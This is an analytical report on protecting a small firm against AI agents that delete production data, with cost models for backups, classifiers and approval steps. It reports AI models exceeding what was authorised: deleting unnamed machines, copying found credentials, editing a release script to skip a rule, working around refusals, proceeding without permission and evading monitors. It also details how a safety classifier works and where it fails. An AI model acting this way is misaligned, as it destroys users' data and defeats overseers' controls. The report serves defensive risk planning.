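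If a backup is missing, somebody should contact the provider within the hour, because the provider may hold a copy that the customer cannot see and may soon delete it. Grigorev discovered around midnight that his support plan did not let him open a technical ticket. He upgraded and got a reply about 40 minutes later. A company can arrange a plan that allows technical tickets in advance and keep the provider's contact details outside the system that might fail.

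### Actions that a restore can repeat

A restored database has no record of what happened after the backup was made. Suppose the booking firm's agent refunds 40 guests at 11:30 and then deletes the database, and staff restore the 11:00 backup. The money has left the bank, but the restored records still show the refunds as due. If the agent resumes work from those records, it may refund all 40 guests a second time. *Always-On Agents* describes this as a known failure, in which a system repeats irreversible actions after a restart instead of compensating for them.

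Before anyone resumes automatic payments or messages, staff should compare the restored records with those of the bank and the mail server. If the firm's payment provider rejects a second request with the same reference, the firm can also attach a unique reference to each refund. The agent must reuse the original reference when it retries, so the firm should derive it from the booking number rather than generate a new one for each attempt.

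### Working without the agent

The business has to keep running while staff restore the data and investigate the agent. PocketOS had to piece bookings together by hand. The booking firm can avoid this by emailing each cottage owner a nightly list of the next fortnight's arrivals, since the agent cannot delete a list that is already in an owner's inbox. Guests can then get into their cottages while the website is down, and staff can write down new bookings and enter them later.

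Somebody also has to do the agent's technical work. While AWS was looking for his database, Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, rebuilt other parts of his infrastructure and prepared an empty database for the restored data. At another firm, the agent's standing instructions might be the only full description of the job. The firm should therefore keep a version written for people and make sure staff have working credentials for each urgent task.

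The firm could check whether staff are still fast enough by switching the agent off for a day each quarter and timing its engineers on the urgent tasks. An engineer who is out of practice and takes 12 minutes per task instead of six can do only 40 in a shift, so the firm would need a second person on a day with 50 urgent tasks.

The agent may well repeat its mistake, even once the website works again. Before restoring its previous access, engineers should have it rerun the task that caused the loss, using the same files and instructions in a test environment. Until it completes that task safely, the agent can work with the monitoring token, which lets it read but not delete, while engineers carry out the changes it proposes.

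## Can a company rely on the vendor's safeguards instead?

Separate backup accounts, restore tests and quarterly drills are a lot of work for a small firm, and the agent it bought already comes with safeguards. The vendor's specialists train the model to avoid destructive actions and test it before release. The vendor also supplies a sandbox and several approval modes. When a fault appears, as with the GPT-5.6 deletions, the vendor can fix it for every customer at once. The booking firm's one engineer could never test an agent as thoroughly, so the firm might reasonably ask why it should repeat this work.

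The vendors' own tests support part of this argument. But "the vendor" is usually several companies, and their safeguards differ in what they can prevent and who can switch them off.

### Who runs each safeguard

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic change what a model tends to do by training it. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that it trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone.

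The maker of an agent product such as Cursor writes the program around the model, including the permission modes that determine which actions run without a person's approval. These modes range from strict, which requires approval for nearly every command, to full access, which requires none. Some products also have an action classifier, a second model that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

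The infrastructure provider, such as Railway, decides whether to carry out a valid deletion request at once, delay it or refuse it.

| Safeguard | Who builds it | Who can weaken it | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Model developer | The developer, with a new version | Knowledge of which systems are live |
| Sandbox and permission modes | Maker of the agent product | The customer's staff, often with one setting | Knowledge of what an approved command will do elsewhere |
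| Action classifier | Maker of the agent product | The customer's staff | Anything missing from the messages and commands it receives |
| Deletion delay or protection | Infrastructure provider | The provider, or anyone whose credential allows it | The reason for the request |

The safeguards at PocketOS came from Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, and none of them stopped the deletion. No single vendor was responsible for checking that the safeguards worked together.

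### How Claude Code approves actions automatically

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one of these safeguards, Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most approval requests with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reassesses anything it flagged, using written reasoning.

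The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and it removes the tools' outputs because a stranger might have planted instructions in them.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands control to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the session instead. This could stop an overnight operations agent halfway through a database migration, so the continuity plan should cover this interruption too.

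Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set contained real dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
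| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure matters most for accidental deletions. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history of the shared code. An engineer who asks an operations agent to "free up some disk space" gives similarly vague consent.

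### Evidence that the safeguards work

A classifier can still catch dangerous commands more reliably than a tired person. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

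The testers worked in a disposable environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer running a live booking system. They also saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. The study is good evidence that a classifier does better than a person who clicks through dozens of requests, but it does not test an engineer who reviews one clearly worded request to delete the live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

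The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

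Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent, Auto-review. The attacks were new to all of these models, but OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The results are encouraging for a firm whose agent reads messages from strangers, but they have less bearing on ordinary mistakes, which cause most of the recorded damage.

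Wang and colleagues provide evidence from outside the vendors. They ran two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, through ten of their rebuilt incidents involving destructive actions. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, all from the rebuild in which the agent loses a user's iCloud files. Both products made that mistake every time. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

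The researchers ran both products unattended and skipped approval requests, so the results measure how the model behaves inside the product, not how well the approval modes work. When they ran the same two models in their own simple program, one caused harm in three of 30 sessions and the other in four. With approvals off, the commercial products therefore added little or no protection beyond the model's own behaviour. Neither product caused harm in its 27 sessions on the other nine incidents, but that is too few sessions to rule out a harm rate of up to about 11%.

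Newer models also seem to do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of its sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models on the same incidents. It avoided several mistakes that most of them made, including the iCloud deletion. But the comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error removed 15. The 12% figure also has an uncertainty range of 9% to 18%, so Wang and colleagues have not clearly shown that Sonnet 5.5 is safer than the best of the older models.

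### What OpenAI's tests of destructive actions measure

OpenAI tests for accidental destruction before it releases a model. In the version of the test used for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the model has to finish a task in a workspace where the testers have deliberately placed somebody else's changes and data in its way. The test checks whether the model overwrites them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

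| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of test runs, as they appear to be, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote protected material in about one run in six. These runs are much harder than ordinary work, so the figure doesn't predict how often a customer will lose data, but it does show that a newer model can score worse than the one it replaces. Part of the drop may come from OpenAI removing the extra instructions to be careful that it had used when testing earlier models. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, had the lowest score, so a firm that switches to it to save money may also lose some protection.

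OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test of Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. The test used simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and similar items were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in 0.0%. When the models also had a written policy on when to ask for approval, which is included by default for users, the rate was 0.0% for both.

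This is a good result, but the published table does not give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how high the true rate might be. The sections on safety and alignment give no score for Astra on the earlier overwrite test, so they don't show whether it beats GPT-5.5's 0.88. Neither test asks the model to administer servers or databases, so a firm with an operations agent has to assume that careful behaviour with emails and project files carries over to storage volumes and backups.

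### Models that go beyond the request

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the new model to replay its employees' coding sessions with simulated tools, and had a monitoring model look for misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It suspects this was partly because the model is more persistent, and says instructions to keep going can strengthen the effect. An operations team might well give an agent such instructions so it finishes repairs overnight.

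OpenAI describes real examples from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it trained. One user authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. In another case, a job could not read its files, so the model searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. This is close to what happened at PocketOS.

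Astra did better in a similar comparison. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and used a monitor to flag actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). But it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, the behaviour that preceded the PocketOS deletion. In one flagged case, a rule allowed releases to production only from the main version of the code, and Astra edited the release script to make an exception.

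A rate of 0.063% sounds negligible. At the booking firm's 73,000 tasks a year, it would mean

73,000 × 34/54,218 ≈ 46 flagged actions a year.

Most of these would probably not destroy anything, since the category also includes uploading confidential files and switching off monitoring. The firm's work also differs from what OpenAI's programmers do. The calculation shows only that "rare" in a vendor's report may still mean almost once a week for a busy agent.

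Models also sometimes try to get around a refusal, which matters for the other layers. In another set of tests, mostly involving low-stakes situations, the model had just met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When Auto-review refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra.

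A model may ask for permission to act and then proceed without the user's answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An operations firm would not normally set such a task, but the result still shows why the program around the model, not the model itself, should enforce confirmation.

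### Settings that switch the safeguards off

Customers can turn off many of the safeguards that vendors advertise, as they had done in the GPT-5.6 deletions that The Decoder reported. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

A safeguard may also depend on the customer's subscription. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans but left it optional for large companies and API customers. An operations agent built on the API would therefore not have had this protection unless someone had switched it on.

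An administrator can set a default mode for the whole company. The administrator should also check whether employees can override it for a single session, because an engineer in a hurry may do so.

### What the vendor cannot see

A vendor doesn't know which of a customer's databases is live unless the customer's systems or staff reveal it. Anthropic's classifier initially trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. Customers can describe the rest of their infrastructure in the classifier's settings, but a firm that has never mapped its credentials cannot describe them accurately.

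Hiding tool outputs from the classifier can also hide evidence of danger. In the Replit rebuild, the agent may read the file that mentions the shared database, but the classifier would receive only the user's request and the command to run the tests. That command looks harmless, so the classifier would probably allow it. Anthropic accepts this kind of information loss to protect against planted instructions, and has since given the classifier some specific facts, such as whether a code repository contains unsaved work.

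A firm therefore can't estimate its risk by multiplying the published error rates. Suppose a model takes the harmful step in 12% of hazardous situations and a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. Multiplying these gives harm in about 2% of those situations, which could be too low because Anthropic measured the 17% on actions that somebody had recognised as dangerous. Many of the harmful commands in the rebuilt incidents looked routine, and the classifier could miss far more of those.

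OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has added a further layer that monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misbehaviour. It also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Monitoring may help OpenAI find a pattern across many customers, but it may not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

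### What a safeguard changes in the calculation

Suppose the booking firm ignores these doubts and assumes that a classifier stops 83% of its agent's destructive errors. The expected number falls from 0.73 a year to

0.73 × 0.17 ≈ 0.12 a year,

or about one every eight years. The expected loss depends on whether the firm has also separated its backups:

| Situation | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
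| Shared credential, no classifier | $365,000 |
| Shared credential, with classifier | $62,050 |
| Separate backup, no classifier | $32,120 |
| Separate backup, with classifier | $5,460 |

The classifier is worth having, and the firm would do best to use it and also separate the backups. If the firm could do only one, separating the backups would save more, even with a generous assumption about the classifier. Once an error gets through, separate backups would also shorten the outage, which a classifier cannot do.

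### Liability and insurance

The contract determines whether a vendor must pay when its agent deletes something, however good the vendor's published test results are. Standard terms for business software commonly exclude lost profits and limit the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer paid over some period, often a year. If the booking firm pays $6,000 a year for its agent and its contract limits liability to one year's fees, it could recover at most $6,000 of a $500,000 loss. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, and some countries restrict by law how far a vendor can exclude liability.

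The firm would also have to establish which company was at fault, and the parties to the PocketOS deletion disagreed about this. A customer who switched on full-access mode, or left a powerful token in a readable file, would have a weaker claim against any vendor. The firm's own logs should therefore also record which settings were active.

Insurance cover depends on similar details. A policy that covers unauthorised access may not cover damage caused by an agent that used a valid credential on the firm's instructions. Another policy may cover accidental deletion by employees but leave it unclear whether a program counts as an employee. Whether the agent is classed as an attacker, an insider or a faulty component could therefore affect which clause applies, and an insurer may not class it the same way as the firm's security team.

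Insurance for lost income often has a waiting period before any payment is due. With a waiting period of 12 hours, the booking firm would have exceeded its eight-hour limit before cover began. An insurer may also require certain kinds of backup and refuse a claim if the firm did not keep them.

The firm can settle much of this in advance by asking its insurer to confirm in writing whether it would pay if an AI agent the firm had authorised used a valid token to delete the live database and its backups, with no outsider involved. If the insurer would pay, the firm can count the money towards surviving the loss, which matters because it has only $300,000 in reserve. The money would not bring back the bookings or shorten the outage.

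### Which safeguards a continuity plan can count

A firm can use a safeguard to lower its estimate of how often a loss will happen, or it can rely on the safeguard to prevent that loss or restore the service in time. Relying on it requires much stronger proof, because the continuity plan will fail if the safeguard does. The firm should be able to test the safeguard with the agent's own credential, and neither the agent nor an employee in a hurry should be able to remove it.

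| Safeguard | How the plan can use it | Proof the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | To lower the estimated frequency | Repeated runs of the firm's own risky tasks on the exact model version |
| Action classifier | To lower the estimated frequency | Published error rates for similar actions, and tests with the firm's own commands |
| Sandbox | To rule out damage to systems it blocks | Failed attempts to reach those systems from inside it, and a setting that staff cannot override |
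| Provider's refusal to delete protected data | To rule out that deletion | A refused deletion of test data by every available route, with a credential that cannot remove the protection |
| Provider's delayed deletion | To restore the deleted item | A timed restore of a test volume that the agent's credential deleted |
| Provider's private disaster copies | Not at all, without a written commitment | A contract that states what the provider will restore and how quickly, and a successful rehearsal |
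| Compensation or insurance | To cover part of the cost | Written confirmation that it applies to the scenario |

Vendors' private copies are the easiest safeguard to overestimate. Railway and Amazon each rescued a customer with a copy the customer had not known about, but that does not entitle other customers to the same help.

The proof also no longer holds when the vendor changes its product. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while Codex kept the July version under the same name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). That update includes no test of destructive actions. The firm should therefore record the exact version it tested and repeat the tests before moving to another. Running the model for these tests need not cost much, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning all their replications on a new model at between $0.54 and $47. Those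 replications do not contain the firm's own databases and tokens, so the firm still has to add its own test cases.

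## What does restricting an agent cost, and when is it worth paying?

Restrictions slow work and cost money, so engineers have a reasonable case against them. An agent that must ask before every step saves little work, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. Waiting for approval can prolong an outage. Human operators also delete databases, and did so long before agents existed.

The booking firm's figures show that the first complaint is serious. Its agent does 200 tasks a day, which would take a person 20 hours. If an engineer needed three minutes to read and answer a request about each task, approvals would take ten hours a day, half the labour the firm bought the agent to save.

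### Work that agents leave unfinished

The replications by Wang and colleagues give some evidence on whether agents still finish their work when a person must confirm it. The table shows how often each model completed the user's task in the simulations that recorded completion.

| Model | No defence | Confirmation by a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
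| GPT-5.6 Sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

GPT-5.6 Luna finished fewer tasks with confirmation. Wang and colleagues think it probably stopped to wait for confirmation, or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. With only 27 sessions, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 45%, so the drop might be due to chance. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it, but the two columns cover different sets of replications, and the tasks in one set may have been easier, so this doesn't show that confirmation helped.

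Other defences seemed to lower GPT-5.6 Luna's task completion rate less. It finished 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with tool-layer checks, though these counts also come from different replications. None of the figures includes the time an agent would spend waiting for a real person to answer.

Anthropic reports that users on its team and enterprise plans who let a classifier approve actions complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This figure may overstate how much manual approval reduces output, since keener users may be more likely to choose automatic approval, and Anthropic sells the product.

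Research on programmers suggests that a restriction slows work most when it uses up people's time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that AI tools increased saved code changes by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by only 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports the researchers' explanation that human steps, such as reviewing changes, had stayed the same and held up the rest.

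If operations work is similar, slowing the agent a little may matter less to a company than it seems, because the agent often has to wait for people anyway. But confirming the agent's actions takes engineers' attention, which is already scarce, while a narrower credential takes none once somebody has set it up.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many requests tend to give each one less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic says users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. The study with paid testers is better evidence, because those testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

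Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Zhong and colleagues explain that users who switch approvals off would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. Reading each one might not help much, because a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file.

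*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy. It also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some users may be replacing approval with supervision. Supervision can work for a long programming job, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

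Frequent approval is also poor evidence that engineers trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Managers therefore can't conclude that the requests are unnecessary just because engineers approve them all.

Code review shows a similar pattern over several months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. These reviewers approved 30.1% of it in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while writing fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the increase.

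*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

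Developers at this company did not have to undo merged changes more often, so the lighter review did no obvious harm. However, He and colleagues point out that this measure can miss defects and incidents. Code review also differs from a permission request because developers can often reverse a bad code change but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

People seem to read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them and each one explains more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they probably reject some plans because of the design rather than any danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan instead of every step. Users then get fewer requests, but their approval covers only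 the steps in the plan. A plan to fix a staging fault would not have included the PocketOS agent's search for another token, so destructive steps outside the plan need their own approval.

### Human error

In April 2022, engineers at Atlassian, which makes project-management software, ran a script to delete an old application from customers' accounts. The script contained the identifiers of whole customer sites instead of the application's. According to Atlassian, it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. The colleagues who reviewed the script checked which command it called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. The deletion interface accepted both site and application identifiers without a warning. TechTarget reported that some customers lost service for up to two weeks.

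The failure resembles the ones at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, although no agent was involved. A valid command acted on the wrong target, and the approval step did not show what the command would do.

Such errors contribute to many outages. ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, found a direct or indirect human role in 66% to 80% of serious incidents. In 2026 the institute reported that failure to follow established procedures is still the leading cause of human-error outages. A confirmation step is one more procedure, so a company can expect people to neglect it too.

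Nobody has the data to tell whether agents make mistakes more often than people. The Uptime figures give the share of incidents in which people played a part, not how often people make mistakes. Suppose two data centres each have ten outages a year, seven of them caused by human error. One makes 1,000 changes a year and the other makes 100,000. Human error causes 70% of outages in both, but the error rate is 0.7% per change in the first and 0.007% in the second.

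The 18% to 33% harm rates that Wang and colleagues found for agents can't be fairly compared with error rates for human engineers, because every session contained a known hazard and no engineers attempted the same tasks. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give engineers and agents the same tasks, tools and hazards, then count the harmful errors in each group.

Even that would not show whether the agent or the engineer does more damage in a year. An agent that makes half as many errors per task as an engineer but does four times as many tasks will cause twice as many losses.

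A company can choose its controls without the comparison. The Atlassian deletion is a reason to put the same limits on engineers rather than remove them from agents. Atlassian (2022) responded by planning "soft deletes", a form of delayed deletion, on all its systems, with several layers of protection. These measures would also limit an agent.

### The break-even rule

Whether a confirmation is worth its cost depends on four quantities:

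- c is the cost of one confirmation.
- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- r is the share of harmful actions that the approver catches.
- L is the loss that the company avoids by refusing a harmful action.

Without a confirmation, the action costs the company p × L on average. With one, the company pays c every time and still suffers the harmful actions that the approver misses, so the average cost is c + (1 − r) × p × L. The confirmation is worth having when

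c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

r × p × L > c.

Suppose an engineer who costs $60 an hour takes three minutes over each request, so that c is $3. The approver catches half of the harmful actions, and each one would cost $500,000. Confirmation then pays if

p > c / (r × L) = $3 / (0.5 × $500,000) = 0.000012,

or 12 in a million.

That threshold is so low that a company could hardly prove its agent falls below it. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to observe about 250,000 similar actions in a row without harm. Deciding by the type of action is more practical. Reading a log file is almost certainly below the threshold, and deleting a storage volume is probably above it.

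The rule leaves out the cost of mistakenly refusing a harmless action, which a company can add to c. It also uses average losses, so a firm that one large loss could bankrupt should be willing to pay more than the rule suggests.

### Which of the booking firm's tasks need approval?

If the firm confirmed all 73,000 of its agent's tasks, it would pay

73,000 × $3 = $219,000 a year.

In the firm's example, one task in 100,000 ends in a destructive error, which makes p 10 in a million on average, slightly below the threshold. The firm expects 0.73 such errors a year. Catching half of them would save

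0.5 × 0.73 × $500,000 = $182,500 a year.

So even if one error would destroy the data and the backups, asking about everything costs $36,500 more than it saves.

Suppose only 1% of the tasks include a destructive step, such as deleting a volume or emptying a table. Confirming those 730 tasks costs $2,190 a year. If all the destructive errors happen in those tasks, p rises to 1 in 1,000, more than 80 times the threshold, and the firm saves the same $182,500.

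The firm may not recognise every destructive step. In the Replit rebuild, the agent wiped the production records by running the software tests, a step the firm would probably not have put on its list. But the 730 confirmation requests would be worth making even if the selected tasks contained only 1.2% of the errors. The other errors would go through unchecked, which is a reason to have other controls as well as the confirmation.

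The number of requests also affects r. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more earlier requests, and an engineer at the firm would reach 50 before noon if every task needed approval. If r fell to 5%, spending the $219,000 would save only $18,250. With two requests a day, the engineer is more likely to read each one properly, though the figure of one half is still invented.

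A slower review may be worth it for so few requests. Suppose the engineer spends ten minutes checking what each command will delete, at a cost of $10 per request, and catches 90% of the errors. The firm then pays $7,300 a year to save $328,500.

Human approval may add less protection if a classifier has already checked the action. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Commands that get past a classifier may also get past a person, so a firm that uses both should not assume their errors are independent.

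### How surviving backups change the answer

A confirmation prevents a smaller loss if the backups survive. The table uses the firm's earlier estimates that a deletion costs $20,000 if a backup survives and $500,000 if none does. It keeps r at one half.

| Situation | Average L | Threshold for p | Saved by catching half the errors | Net result of confirming all tasks | Net result of confirming the 1% |
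|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential reaches data and backups | $500,000 | 12 in a million | $182,500 | −$36,500 | +$180,310 |
| Separate backup that fails 5% of the time | $44,000 | 136 in a million | $16,060 | −$202,940 | +$13,870 |
| Backup that always survives | $20,000 | 300 in a million | $7,300 | −$211,700 | +$5,110 |

Requiring confirmation only for destructive tasks saves more than it costs in all three cases, but the net saving is much smaller once the backups are safe. Whether it is worth the cost can then depend on how carefully people read the requests. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and the backup always survived, the requests would save $1,986 a year and cost $2,190. With the shared credential, an engineer who caught the same share of errors would still save the firm nearly $50,000.

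The firm could therefore drop some confirmations once it has separated and tested its backups. It should still require confirmation for actions that a backup can't reverse, such as payments and messages to guests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from an action. This would help the approver judge whether a mistake would cost $20,000 or $500,000.

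The $500,000 figure is invented, but losses of this order occur. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that 57% of major incidents cost more than $100,000. That percentage covers data-centre operators, many of them much larger than the booking firm.

### Approval during an outage

When a service is down, waiting for a person to confirm an agent's action can prolong the outage. Goel compared six ways of restricting agents and rated human approval worst for delay and for the agent's autonomy, but he based the ratings on his own judgement rather than measurement. There seem to be no published figures on how often approval has prolonged an outage. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, but these were code reviews, not emergency requests.

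The break-even rule can include the delay. Suppose the booking website fails at three in the morning, each hour of downtime costs the firm $5,000, and the engineer on call takes half an hour to wake up and answer. One confirmation now costs

c = $3 + 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,503,

and the threshold for p rises from 12 in a million to about 1 in 100. A restart or a switch to a spare server is unlikely to be that dangerous, so the agent should be able to do either without asking. If three steps each needed approval, the waiting alone would use up an hour and a half of the firm's four-hour RTO.

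The chance that a deletion causes harm during an outage may well exceed the higher threshold. The system is already faulty, the agent has often been told to fix it quickly, and Wang and colleagues identified pressure in the task as one cause of harm. The firm can also reduce the wait. If a second engineer on duty answered within five minutes, a confirmation would cost about $420 and the threshold would fall to about 1 in 600.

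The agent can often restore service without deleting anything. If a disk is full, the agent can enlarge the volume at once and leave the old files for an engineer to review in the morning. A night of extra storage costs very little compared with an hour of downtime. The firm should decide in advance, rather than during an outage, which emergency steps the agent may take alone.

### Restrictions ranked by cost

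Some restrictions cost money once and others every time the agent acts. The table starts with those that mainly need work at the beginning. The amounts are rough estimates for a firm of this size, assuming an engineer's time costs $60 an hour.

| Restriction | Cost to set up | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection on live databases | Minutes for each database | An engineer has to lift it for each genuine deletion |
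| Separate credentials and account for backups | About two days' work | Storage and restore tests, but nothing per task |
| Production credentials moved out of the agent's reach | A few days' work | A repeated search for new ones, but nothing per task |
| Narrow permissions | A few days' work | Updates when the agent's job changes, and some blocked tasks |
| Classifier or other gate | Configuration | A little computing and delay on each checked action, and some harmless actions blocked |
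| Confirmation of destructive steps | A separate channel for requests | $2,190 a year |
| Confirmation of every task | The same channel | $219,000 a year, plus delays |
| No access to production | None | $438,000 a year of engineers' time |

The upper rows still involve some later work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A firm will have little of this work if its agent does the same job every month, and much more if it keeps giving the agent new tools.

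Separating the backups is still an easy decision. Two days' work costs $960, and the firm might pay another $2,400 a year for storage, but its expected annual loss falls from $365,000 to $32,120. The change would be worthwhile even at 20 times the price. It also wouldn't slow the agent down or require it to ask for permission.

It makes sense to start with the cheapest restrictions that greatly reduce the loss, then recalculate what the next one would add. Once the firm has separated its backups, requiring confirmation for destructive tasks saves about $14,000 a year after costs, down from $180,000. Narrow permissions would reduce that saving further, because the agent could attempt fewer destructive steps. Requiring confirmation for every task loses money from the start, so the engineer's objection is right about that restriction but weak against those in the upper rows.

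The last row shows what the firm would give up by keeping the agent away from production. Engineers would need 7,300 hours a year, worth $438,000, to do the agent's 73,000 tasks. With a shared credential, the expected loss of $365,000 cancels most of that benefit, and a single deletion would cost more than the firm's $300,000 reserve. With a separate backup, the expected loss is about 7% of the benefit. These figures exclude the price of the agent and the mistakes engineers would make doing the work themselves.
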